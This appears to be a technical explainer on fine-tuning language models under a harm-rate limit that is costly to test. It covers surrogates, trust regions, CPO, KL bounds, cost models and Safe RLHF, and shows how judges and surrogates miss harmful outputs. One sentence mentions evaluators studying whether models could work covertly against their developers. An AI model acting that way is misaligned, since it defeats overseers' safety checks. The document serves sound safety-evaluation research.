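# Constrained fine-tuning of models with expensive safety evaluations

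## Improving a model under a safety limit that is costly to test

Fine-tuning trains a language model further after its general training on a large body of text. A developer supplies examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that people prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The aim may be better code or more accurate medical advice. The same adjustments can change how the model answers dangerous requests, even when the training data contain none. Constrained fine-tuning tries to improve the model while keeping harmful behaviour below a stated limit.

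A *safety constraint* might require that at most 0.1% of a model's responses to a given set of prompts be harmful. Checking this takes a *full safety test*, which usually needs people. Raters read responses one at a time, or the model spends weeks with red teams, groups of specialists who try to provoke harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights thousands of times, so developers can't repeat the full test after every change. Between full tests they use *surrogates*, which are inexpensive estimates of whether the model meets the constraint. One common surrogate is a cost model, a network trained on human labels to score how harmful a response is.

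### The constrained problem

Write θ for the model's weights, J(θ) for its performance on the task, H(θ) for its *harm rate* (the share of responses that the full test counts as harmful on a stated set of prompts) and d for the limit. The developer's problem is then to

maximise J(θ) subject to H(θ) ≤ d.

A model that meets the condition is *feasible*. This way of stating the problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots that collected rewards and also incurred costs, each with its own limit. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is feasible if each expected cost stays within its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. If a harmful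 response costs 1 and any other response costs 0, the expected cost is the harm rate. A developer can also set separate limits for categories such as medical advice and violence, so that a low overall average does not hide a high harm rate in one category.

The developer could instead penalise harm, choosing a weight λ and maximising J(θ) − λH(θ) with no limit on H(θ). Suppose model A scores 70 out of 100 on the task with a harm rate of 0.05%, and model B scores 74 with a harm rate of 0.3%. If λ is 10 points per percentage point of harm, A's penalised score is 69.5 and B's is 71, so the developer selects B, whose harm rate is three times a limit of 0.1%. Doubling λ reverses the order, with A at 69 and B at 68. But a large enough gain in performance still outweighs the added harm. If training then produces a model C that scores 80 with a harm rate of 0.4%, C's penalised score is 72 and the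 developer selects C.

In many problems, some value of λ gives the same answer as the limit, but that value depends on which models training can reach, and the developer does not know it beforehand. Some methods raise λ during training whenever the estimated harm rate exceeds d, which requires a running estimate of H. Achiam and colleagues also favour constraints for a practical reason, which is that stating a reward and some limits can be easier than building the desired behaviour into the reward alone. A manager or regulator can argue about a ceiling of 0.1%, but hardly about a value of λ. A weakness of the constraint is that it gives no credit for cutting harm from 0.09% to 0.01%.

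Both forms, the constraint and the penalty, appear in developers' rules for releasing models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a constraint by barring the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk sufficiently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified, which is closer to a penalty with an unstated weight.

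### What a full test costs

Low limits are expensive to verify because harmful responses are rare. Suppose the true harm rate is p and the judgments are independent. The chance that n judgments turn up no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

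p ≈ 3/n.

A developer needs about 3,000 judgments with no harmful responses to support a limit of 0.1%, or roughly 4,750 if one response is harmful.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses an illustrative price of $5 per human judgment, so rating 10,000 responses costs $50,000. At that price, the 3,000 clean judgments needed for a safety limit of 0.1% cost $15,000. The cost is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 0.01% needs 30,000 judgments and costs $150,000. Testing against the 0.1% limit after each of 1,000 training steps would cost $15 million.

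Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule assumes independent judgments. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 questions in ten paraphrases each, and the model treats all paraphrases of a question alike, the developer has in effect run 300 tests and the bound is 1%. The bound also does not cover kinds of prompts that are missing from the set.

Expert red-teaming is better measured in months than in dollars per judgment. Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months, according to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In November 2026 the commentator TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described an agreement under which the evaluation group Apollo Research places six people inside OpenAI for four months. They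 spend those 24 person-months on questions such as whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. By the time such work is finished, the developer may well be training another model.

Automated testing costs far less. Saha and colleagues give a price of $0.01 per verdict for a *judge model*, a language model that grades responses in place of a human, so 3,000 verdicts would cost $30. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) ran an automated red-teaming system that produced two sets of test prompts for $116 in about 15.4 hours, without human annotation. The system measures how often a deliberate search for failures succeeds, which differs from the harm rate on a fixed set of prompts.

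Verdicts from judge models also include the judges' errors. Gautam and colleagues compared the majority vote of three judge models with human labels on 1,100 responses. Averaged over three datasets, the vote caught 86% of the responses that humans had labelled harmful. If that share held for a new model, 3,000 responses without a flag would support a limit of about 0.12% on harmful responses, only slightly weaker than the 0.1% that perfect judges would support. But training may change the style of the harmful responses, and with it the share that the judges catch. Measuring the new share would require fresh human labels.

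Querying the judge again does not remove this doubt. Saha and colleagues treat a judge's score as the true score plus random noise that averages to zero, and they save almost half the queries by repeating mainly those whose scores vary most. But if a judge consistently misreads some kind of harm, its errors do not average to zero, and more queries only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

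### The cycle of estimating, training and testing

Constrained reinforcement learning has faced a milder form of the same problem. Achiam and colleagues could not tell whether a proposed policy satisfied the constraints without evaluating it, so they replaced the objective and the constraints with surrogates. These could be estimated from the current policy's behaviour and are accurate for policies close to it. Their simulator returned the constraint costs of every action for free, so they could measure the current policy afresh at each step. With human raters, even that measurement is expensive, so one surrogate has to be used for many steps in a row.

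The full tests and the surrogate then fit together in a cycle:

1. **Estimate.** The developer starts from a model that has passed the full test and builds a surrogate for the harm rate of nearby models.
2. **Choose an update.** An *update* is any change to the weights, from one training step to a whole run. The developer picks a direction that should raise performance and a size that keeps the model within the *trust region*, the neighbourhood in which the surrogate deserves reliance. A common way to draw the boundary is a cap on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output distribution lies from the old one's.
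3. **Train.** The surrogate guides the training and can stop it early. A model that meets the limit by the surrogate's estimate is *surrogate-feasible*, which is weaker than feasible.
4. **Test.** The developer proposes the updated model as a *candidate* and puts it through the full safety test, with a rule for passing that was in place before the results came in.
5. **Accept, shrink or revert.** A candidate that passes becomes the new starting point. After a failure the developer can shrink the trust region and try a shorter update, or revert to the last accepted model and look for another direction. In every case the test results are new data for correcting the surrogate.

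A budget of $150,000 pays for ten full tests of 3,000 judgments each. Over 2,000 training steps, that allows one test every 200 steps, and only the surrogate can detect problems between tests.

A *false acceptance* happens when the surrogate or the test passes an unsafe response or model, and a *needless rejection* happens when it rejects a safe one. The two trade off even in the full test. A rule that requires 3,000 clean judgments passes a model with a harm rate of exactly 0.1% about 5% of the time, but it passes a model at 0.05%, half the limit, only about 22% of the time, and one at 0.01% about 74% of the time. To reduce needless rejections without increasing false acceptances, developers have to collect more judgments and allow a few failures among them.

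If the surrogate wrongly passes a model, the full test will probably expose the mistake, and the developer will have used one test. If it wrongly rejects a model, the developer never sends that model to the raters and so never learns of the error. A surrogate can therefore look reliable in the test records while it blocks useful improvements. The worst case for deployment is that the surrogate and the full test both wrongly pass a model, because there is no later check before it reaches users.

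OpenAI went through something like this cycle on a large scale in 2026. Its August report, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, says that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tested and hardened its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold and used smaller training runs to gather evidence about behaviour. The smaller runs are a surrogate for the large one, so they inform the decision only to the extent that the large run behaves like them.

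### When developers retest a changed model

The leading developers use triggers to decide when a model has changed enough that an old test result no longer counts and they need to reassess it. Their safety frameworks cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than everyday harm rates, but they face the same choice between a costly assessment and a cheap indication that one is due.

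The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes the two levels explicit. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories run lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they define by, for example, elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or user access. The results can lead to a full assessment. Signatories must also complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market, and again when the Code's conditions for updating their report to the regulator apply, although they need not repeat parts that are still valid.

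Compute is the easiest trigger to measure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic used to start full testing after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms) or after six months of fine-tuning. More compute usually brings more capability, so it is a partial indicator of risk. But it is little help in detecting a short fine-tuning run that weakens a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Such a run would not reach the fourfold threshold, and the six-month rule could leave it untested for half a year.

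Some developers still schedule reports by elapsed time, although that rule is no longer in use. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. Elapsed time accounts for some changes that compute doesn't, such as new tools around a model or new ways of misusing it. But a model can change a lot in a week or very little in six months.

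Other triggers depend on a judgement about capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Google repeats the assessment for a later version if its capabilities have increased materially and the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To decide whether this has happened, Google examines checkpoints (saved versions of the model) at the end of a post-training run (the stage that includes fine-tuning). It considers their origin, size, the kinds of data they handle and their scores on general benchmarks, and it may add light versions of its danger tests. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater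 risks than those models, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Capability is a reasonable guide to risk when the danger lies in what a model can do, but a harm rate also depends on how readily the model complies with harmful requests. A candidate can comply with more of them than its predecessor even if the two score the same on every general benchmark, so a developer with a harm-rate limit cannot use unchanged scores to justify skipping the safety test.

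A developer can also skip a full assessment when a model is similar to one already tested. OpenAI does not consider a new report necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The last exemption requires an estimate of how safe the model is, which is what a full assessment would measure. OpenAI may still run light tests when it releases an updated model or suspects a change in risk. Before deployment, it relies first on scalable evaluations, which it describes as proxies, and then considers further evidence such as expert red-teaming. Some of the scalable evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous threshold. But OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them, so a low score is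 weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold. This is one reason to keep a safety margin.

OpenAI has tied further checks to the stage of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. Tying reviews to these moves accounts for exposure, since more people can reach the model after each one, but changes to the weights within a stage need another check.

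None of these triggers has a numerical threshold such as 0.1%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies have since revised several of the frameworks, but the 2026 versions still depend on words such as "material" and "significantly". Without a value for the limit d, two people can read the same test results and disagree about whether a candidate is feasible, and a better surrogate will not resolve the disagreement.

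## Estimating the constraint near the current model and limiting the step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, uses surrogates to predict the constraint values of nearby policies from the current policy's samples. It limits each update because the predictions become less accurate as the new policy moves further from the current one. In language models, one source of error in these predictions can disappear, but another becomes much worse because harmful responses are rare.

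### Predicting cost from the current policy's samples

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The state is whatever the policy can observe, such as a robot's position or the text so far. A cost incurred after t steps is weighted by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so later costs count less than earlier ones. J_C(π) is the expected total of these weighted costs. If γ is 0.99 and a policy incurs a cost of 1 at every step, J_C(π) is 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

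The *advantage* A_C(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π throughout. Suppose a robot near a ditch has an expected future cost of 2 under π, and turning left raises this to 2.5. Turning left has a cost advantage of 0.5, which is bad despite the name.

For a new policy π′, the change in expected cost is exactly

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ),

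where the average covers the states that π′ visits and the actions that it takes there. Samples from π can stand in for the actions of π′ after a simple correction: if π′ takes some action twice as often as π, each recorded instance counts twice. Correcting the states is much harder, since a few different actions early on can lead to places that π never reached. CPO leaves the states as they are and averages over those that π visited. Its surrogate constraint is therefore

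J_C(π) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

with states from π and actions from π′. The surrogate and its gradient equal the true ones at π′ = π, so the error is small for small updates. To keep updates small, CPO adds a trust region: the KL divergence between π′ and π, averaged over the visited states, may not exceed a radius δ.

### How wrong the prediction can be

Achiam and colleagues bound the error from using the wrong states. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the actions of π′.

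1. The error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the state frequencies of the two policies.
2. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average *total variation* between the policies. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2). Inside the trust region it therefore averages at most √(δ/2).

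The product of these factors is the most by which a policy that satisfies the surrogate can exceed the limit:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the square root is about 0.141, the numerator about 0.0014 and the denominator 0.0001, so the excess can reach about 14 cost units. The limits in the robot experiments were all 10 or lower. Those experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the possible excess to 56 with the same δ and ε. The bound also assumes exact advantages, but the algorithm has to estimate them from samples.

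A stricter version of the update adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost and requires the sum to stay below d. This guarantees that the constraint holds if the advantages are exact. But reducing the possible excess from 14 units to 0.1 at the same ε would require shrinking δ by a factor of 20,000, to about 0.0000005. The actual reduction needed is somewhat smaller, because ε also falls as the policies get closer. Steps that small would make training impractically slow, so Achiam and colleagues dropped the error term, kept a fixed trust region and accepted that some updates would break the constraint.

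The practical algorithm simplifies the problem further. If Δ is the change in the weights, g the gradient of the reward, b the gradient of the surrogate cost and F the curvature of the KL divergence, CPO solves

maximise gᵀΔ subject to J_C(π) + bᵀΔ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ.

With one constraint, CPO can compute the solution with a formula. Because the linear and quadratic approximations are imperfect, CPO then shortens the step until the estimated cost and KL divergence are within their limits. This check uses the same samples that produced the step, so it can't detect whether those samples were unrepresentative. If the current policy is over the cost limit and no allowed step would bring it back under it, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the estimated cost fastest.

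*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if the penalty weight rises during training, a policy may violate its constraints while the weight is still adapting. CPO calculates the weight from scratch at every update, which avoids this delay, but it is more complex to implement.

### The robot experiments

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task the robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In another they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept constraint costs close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task tested. A gradually adapting penalty usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training, but not always during it. On the ant's circle task, it kept costs near the limit until around the 350th iteration, when the ant learned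 to run and costs jumped.

Fixed penalties did badly on the same task. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant pursued rewards and incurred very high constraint costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

CPO's approximation errors still caused some constraint violations. Achiam and colleagues removed almost all of them by adding a margin to the constraint cost, equal to a small learned network's estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. The policies had only thousands of parameters, and each update used 50,000 or 100,000 simulated time steps, all with known constraint costs. Human judgments of 50,000 steps at $5 each would cost $250,000 per update.

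### From robot steps to whole responses

One way to describe a language model as a policy, used in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), is to treat each token, or word fragment, as an action and the text so far as the state. The state problem then applies in full, because an early token changes every later state. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the classical error bound for a 4,096-token response with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token. The bound was 1,677, even though the reward ranges only from 0 to 1. Their improved bounds are between 4 and 8 in the same example, which is still too large to rule anything out.

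The other description treats the whole response as one action. If the prompts come from a fixed set, the old and new models face exactly the same states, and the error from shifted states vanishes. The bound that Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows this directly: its error term contains the factor T(T − 1), where T is the number of actions, and is zero when T = 1. The harm rate of the new model is then exactly

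H(π′) = average of c(x, y) · π′(y|x)/π(y|x),

where the prompts x come from the fixed set, the responses y come from the current model, and c is again 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

This holds only for single responses. In a long conversation, or when a model operates software, the model's output affects what it sees next, so the states shift again. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) adapts CPO's update to such agents. Its constraint is a minimum coverage rate, and its objective includes the fees for calling other models.

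Even for single responses, the formula is exact only with unlimited samples and correct labels. In practice three errors remain.

**Sampling.** A model with a harm rate of 0.1% gives about three harmful responses in a sample of 3,000. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that the relative variance of an estimate based on such a count is on the order of 1/(pN) for N samples and a violation probability p. Here that means a standard error of nearly 60% of the harm rate. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100,000 judgments, or $500,000 at $5 each. Worse, reweighting can't account for harmful responses that are missing from the sample. Suppose the current model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million responses and the update raises this to once in a hundred. A sample of 3,000 old responses has only a 0.3% chance of containing that answer,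 so the surrogate will almost certainly miss this increase of one percentage point in the harm rate.

CPO replaces the formula with a linear approximation in the weights. If the harm rate rises slowly at first and then quickly, the approximation underestimates it by an amount that depends on the rate's curvature.

**Wrong labels.** The estimate inherits any consistent errors of the judge or cost model that supplied the labels.

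### What a KL limit guarantees

A limit on KL divergence requires no harm labels during training. If the distribution of responses barely changes, the share of harmful responses barely changes either, however the raters define harm. The developer can bound the new model's harm rate using the starting model's measured harm rate and the new model's KL divergence from the starting model. A smaller limit on the divergence gives a tighter bound.

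Pinsker's inequality, which bounded CPO's error above, also bounds the change in the share of responses of any kind, including harmful ones. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses it to justify KL limits in training language models. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the bound is √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A model that starts at a harm rate of 0.1% could therefore end up at 10.1%, about a hundred times the limit. To guarantee a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points, the developer would have to cap the divergence at 2 × 0.001², or 0.000002 nats.

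Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events, and a sharper bound takes the starting rate into account. Sorting responses into harmful and harmless discards information, so it cannot increase the KL divergence. If h is the old harm rate and h′ the new one, then

h′·ln(h′/h) + (1 − h′)·ln((1 − h′)/(1 − h)) ≤ KL(new‖old).

Solving for the largest h′ with h = 0.1% gives the right-hand column below.

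| KL limit (nats) | Highest harm rate by Pinsker | Highest harm rate by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.002 | 3.3% | 0.36% |
| 0.0002 | 1.1% | 0.17% |
| 0.000002 | 0.2% | 0.106% |

Under the sharper bound, the rate of harmful responses can rise from 0.1% to 0.2% only if the KL divergence reaches about 0.0004 nats, a limit 200 times looser than Pinsker's. That is still a very small change for a whole response, which may contain thousands of tokens. Both bounds assume the worst case, in which the entire change makes harmful responses more likely. Most of the divergence from an update that improves coding will usually come from other changes in behavior, but the developer can't identify those changes from the KL divergence alone.

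The direction of the divergence matters too. KL(new‖old) averages over the new model's responses and is large when the new model often produces responses that the old one almost never produced. KL(old‖new) averages over the old model's responses. For the dangerous answer whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, KL(new‖old) is about 0.08 nats and KL(old‖new) is only 0.01, so a limit of 0.02 nats on KL(old‖new) would allow an update that the same limit on KL(new‖old) would block. For a model with a starting harm rate of 0.1%, limiting KL(old‖new) to 0.02 nats allows a harm rate of up to 2.4%, twice the figure in the table.

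All of these guarantees cover only the prompts used to measure the KL divergence. Li and colleagues give a simple construction in which one context has a divergence of 1 nat and every other context has none. If that context has a probability of 0.1%, the average is only 0.001 nats. If the rare context is a request for dangerous information, a divergence of 1 nat can raise the harm rate on such requests from 0.1% to about 22%, while the average is still 0.001 nats. A developer who fine-tunes on programming questions therefore has to measure the divergence on dangerous prompts separately. Limits for each prompt, as in *QUATRO* (2026), or for each output token, as in *TROLL* (2025), prevent a low average from hiding a large local change, but they too apply only where the model is trained or measured.

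Both methods measure the divergence from the previous policy, which may not have passed a full test. By the sharper bound, an update of 0.02 nats can raise the harm rate from 0.1% to 1.2%, and a second update of the same size can raise it to about 4%. To extend a test result to later models, the developer must measure the total divergence from the last model that passed. The developer should also use that model itself rather than an imitation of it, because *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to an approximate imitator of a trusted policy can be a weaker restriction than staying close to the policy itself. The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator, but there may then be no policy close enough to it.

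Much current language model training has no explicit KL limit on each update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one for the token that the model produced. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops rewarding further movement. Qi and colleagues call the ratio a noisy one-sample estimate of the real divergence. In their example, the probability of a common token falls from 99% to 80%. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO does not limit the change, although a fifth of the responses may now continue differently. If that token begins a refusal, the effect on safety could be severe.

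They also object that PPO is too strict with rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100, although the probability has changed by only about one percentage point. Their alternative, which limits an estimate of the divergence itself, trained more stably and scored higher on mathematics problems. But when the harm limit is 0.1%, one percentage point is ten times the permitted total, so a rule that improves learning by tolerating such changes needs a separate safety check.

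### Reshaping the region and bounding the tail

Later methods are designed to correct CPO's tendency to overshoot. They were tested on simulated tasks, mostly with robots, where costs are free to observe, so the results show how the update rules compare when data are plentiful.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute the overshooting partly to noisy cost estimates and partly to CPO's constraint having no influence until the policy is close to the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, measures distance as the KL divergence plus a barrier term that grows as the predicted cost uses up the remaining margin, so updates tend to run alongside the limit instead of straight at it. With a logarithmic barrier, a weight of 1 and a radius of 0.01, a single update may use at most about 13% of the margin. A model at 0.06% with a limit of 0.1% could then move only to about 0.065%,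 and each later step towards the limit would be shorter.

If costs were known exactly, every policy in the reshaped region would be safe. But the barrier depends on the new policy's cost, which is unknown before the policy runs, so C-TRPO estimates it with the same kind of surrogate as CPO. If the policy crosses the limit, C-TRPO reduces its cost to below 80% of the limit before pursuing reward again. Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks. It earned competitive rewards and accumulated fewer violations during training than the other high-reward methods. On average, it finished within the limit, unlike CPO. These experiments used a different barrier, x·log x, whose strength depends on the units of the cost. If the cost were a harm rate expressed as a small fraction, this barrier would have almost no effect until the policy reached the limit, and C-TRPO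 would behave much like CPO.

An independent comparison in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) was less favourable. It reran C-TRPO on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, and C-TRPO ended above the limit in three. In one of these, steering a simulated car to buttons, C-TRPO's cost was 34.8 and CPO's was 33.3. An average over tasks can hide such failures.

Their own method, CSPO, focuses on getting back under the limit after a violation. If the surrogate exceeds the limit, the shortest distance back is the excess divided by the surrogate's steepness. A fixed penalty ignores steepness, so it overshoots where the cost changes quickly and recovers slowly where it is flat. CSPO adjusts its correction for steepness and ends a round of updates early if the KL divergence gets too large. It finished below the limit in all nine tasks and earned the highest reward of the compliant methods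 in all four navigation tasks. On the simulated cheetah, however, C-TRPO earned a reward of 2,749 to CSPO's 2,008 at almost the same cost.

CSPO corrects the model only after the surrogate has crossed its limit. A developer who can run few full tests would have to set that limit well below the real one, so that the model can exceed it temporarily without violating the real constraint. Belouadah and colleagues also note that the method relies on accurate cost gradients, and that gradient estimates may be noisy when costs are sparse.

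The Cantelli method of Tangri and Calliess, which they call Canary, changes the constraint itself. CPO limits the average cost, and an acceptable average can include a few disasters. Canary limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold L. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To keep the probability of exceeding L below τ, it is enough that

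L − μ ≥ σ·√(1/τ − 1).

For τ = 2%, the square root is 7, so the average cost must be seven standard deviations below the threshold. For τ = 0.1%, it must be almost 32 standard deviations below.

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022), an earlier trust-region method, also limited the tail, but it assumed that total costs follow a bell curve, in which case a margin of about two standard deviations would be enough to keep the violation rate at 2%. Tangri and Calliess checked this assumption on their trained policies and found that in one task, violations would occur about once in a billion runs under a bell curve, but the true rate was about two million times higher.

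The limit on violations was 2% in three tasks, and each method was trained 30 times. CPO received a cost of 1 for every run that exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Violations, CPO | Violations, Canary | Reward, CPO | Reward, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | 3.0% | 0.2% | 203 | 81 |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 6.0% | 1.1% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

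Canary met the limit on average in every task, and in 87% to 100% of training runs, but it earned 30% to 67% less reward than CPO. It met the limit largely because Cantelli's inequality is loose. In the ant and point-robot tasks, every run ended up violating the Cantelli constraint that Canary was trying to enforce, but most still met the 2% limit.

Canary's other advantage is that its estimates need not become noisier as the limit gets stricter. CPO's cost of 0 or 1 gives information only when a violation occurs, whereas Canary's mean and standard deviation get information from every run with a nonzero cost. This helps only if nonzero costs are common. If humans label responses "harmful" or "harmless" and the harm rate is 0.1%, then 99.9% of the costs are zero, and Canary's estimates would be about as noisy as a simple count. To keep its advantage, Canary would need a graded score for every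 response, such as the output of a cost model.

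## Learned harm scores as constraints in training

An algorithm can use a cost model to score every training sample without a human rater. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model under a limit on such a score. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's preferences. Later methods apply the limit differently, train the cost model differently, or both.

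### From harm labels to a score

In ordinary RLHF, raters choose the better of two responses. If one response answers a dangerous question thoroughly and the other refuses, each rater has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues had raters judge the two separately. Raters first labelled each response as harmful or harmless, with harmless meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall ranking. Raters still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons, which limits how accurately any network can learn them.

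The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm labels and rankings train the cost model. Suppose workers ranked response y₁ as more harmful than y₂. The cost model C learns by minimising

−ln σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − ln σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂·C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term pushes the score of y₁ above that of y₂. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

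If y₁ is harmful with a score of 2 and y₂ is harmless with a score of −1, the terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to 1.38, because the harmless response now incorrectly has a positive score. Training on rankings alone would not favor either set of scores over the other, so a limit of zero on the model's output would be arbitrary.

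### Adjusting the penalty during training

Ideally every response would score zero or less. Training cannot ensure this for every possible response, so Safe RLHF limits the average score instead. Let v be the average score minus the threshold, so that the model is surrogate-feasible when v ≤ 0. The algorithm trains the model to maximise the average reward minus λ·v, where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that changes during training. It alternates between updating the model and updating λ by the rule

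ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·v,

where α sets the speed of adjustment. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the threshold was −3, which left a margin below zero. If the average score is −1, then v is −1 − (−3) = 2. The logarithm of λ rises from 0 to 0.08, and λ from 1 to about 1.083. Since the algorithm divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, the weight on harm rises from 50% to 52%. If the average score is −4, v is −1 and λ falls by about 4%.

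The rule reacts slowly when λ is small. At λ = 0.1, the same excess of 2 raises λ by only 0.8%, so a model that has long stayed within the limit may exceed it for many steps before the penalty is strong enough. The algorithm also estimates v from a moving average of recent scores, which adds to the delay.

Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harm during training, did better than training with a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but they improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, according to comparisons by GPT-4.

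### Three rounds of training and relabelling

Dai and colleagues ran the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often complied with harmful requests. In each round, they sampled three to six responses per prompt from the latest model and had workers label and rank them. They then trained new reward and cost models, followed by the language model. The first round used mostly public safety prompts. Before the second and third rounds, researchers red-teamed the latest model and added prompts that had exposed new weaknesses.

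Workers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful on a separate set of evaluation prompts, which included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. After three rounds, the figure was 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. The final rate is still about 25 times a limit of 0.1%.

Each new round fixes the cost model where the previous round's training made it unreliable. The first cost model was trained on Alpaca-7B's responses, most of which were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. After the first round, red-teamers found responses that refused a request but gave harmful information while refusing. A cost model trained on few such responses may score them as safe. Labelling the new responses corrects these scores, and the red-team prompts add situations to the training data that the public prompts lacked.

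The cost model classified responses as harmful or harmless with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The drop may not mean that the later cost models were worse, because the later responses were probably harder to classify. But an error rate of about one in seven is very large compared with a harm limit of one in a thousand. The labels are also always out of date, because they describe the previous model's responses, and training then moves the model towards any new responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

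### Harmless responses that offset harmful ones

A limit on the average score allows responses with very low scores to offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model gives one response with a score of −10 and another with a score of 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although half the responses are harmful. If all responses scored either −10 or 5, a stricter limit of −3 would still allow up to 47% of them to be harmful.

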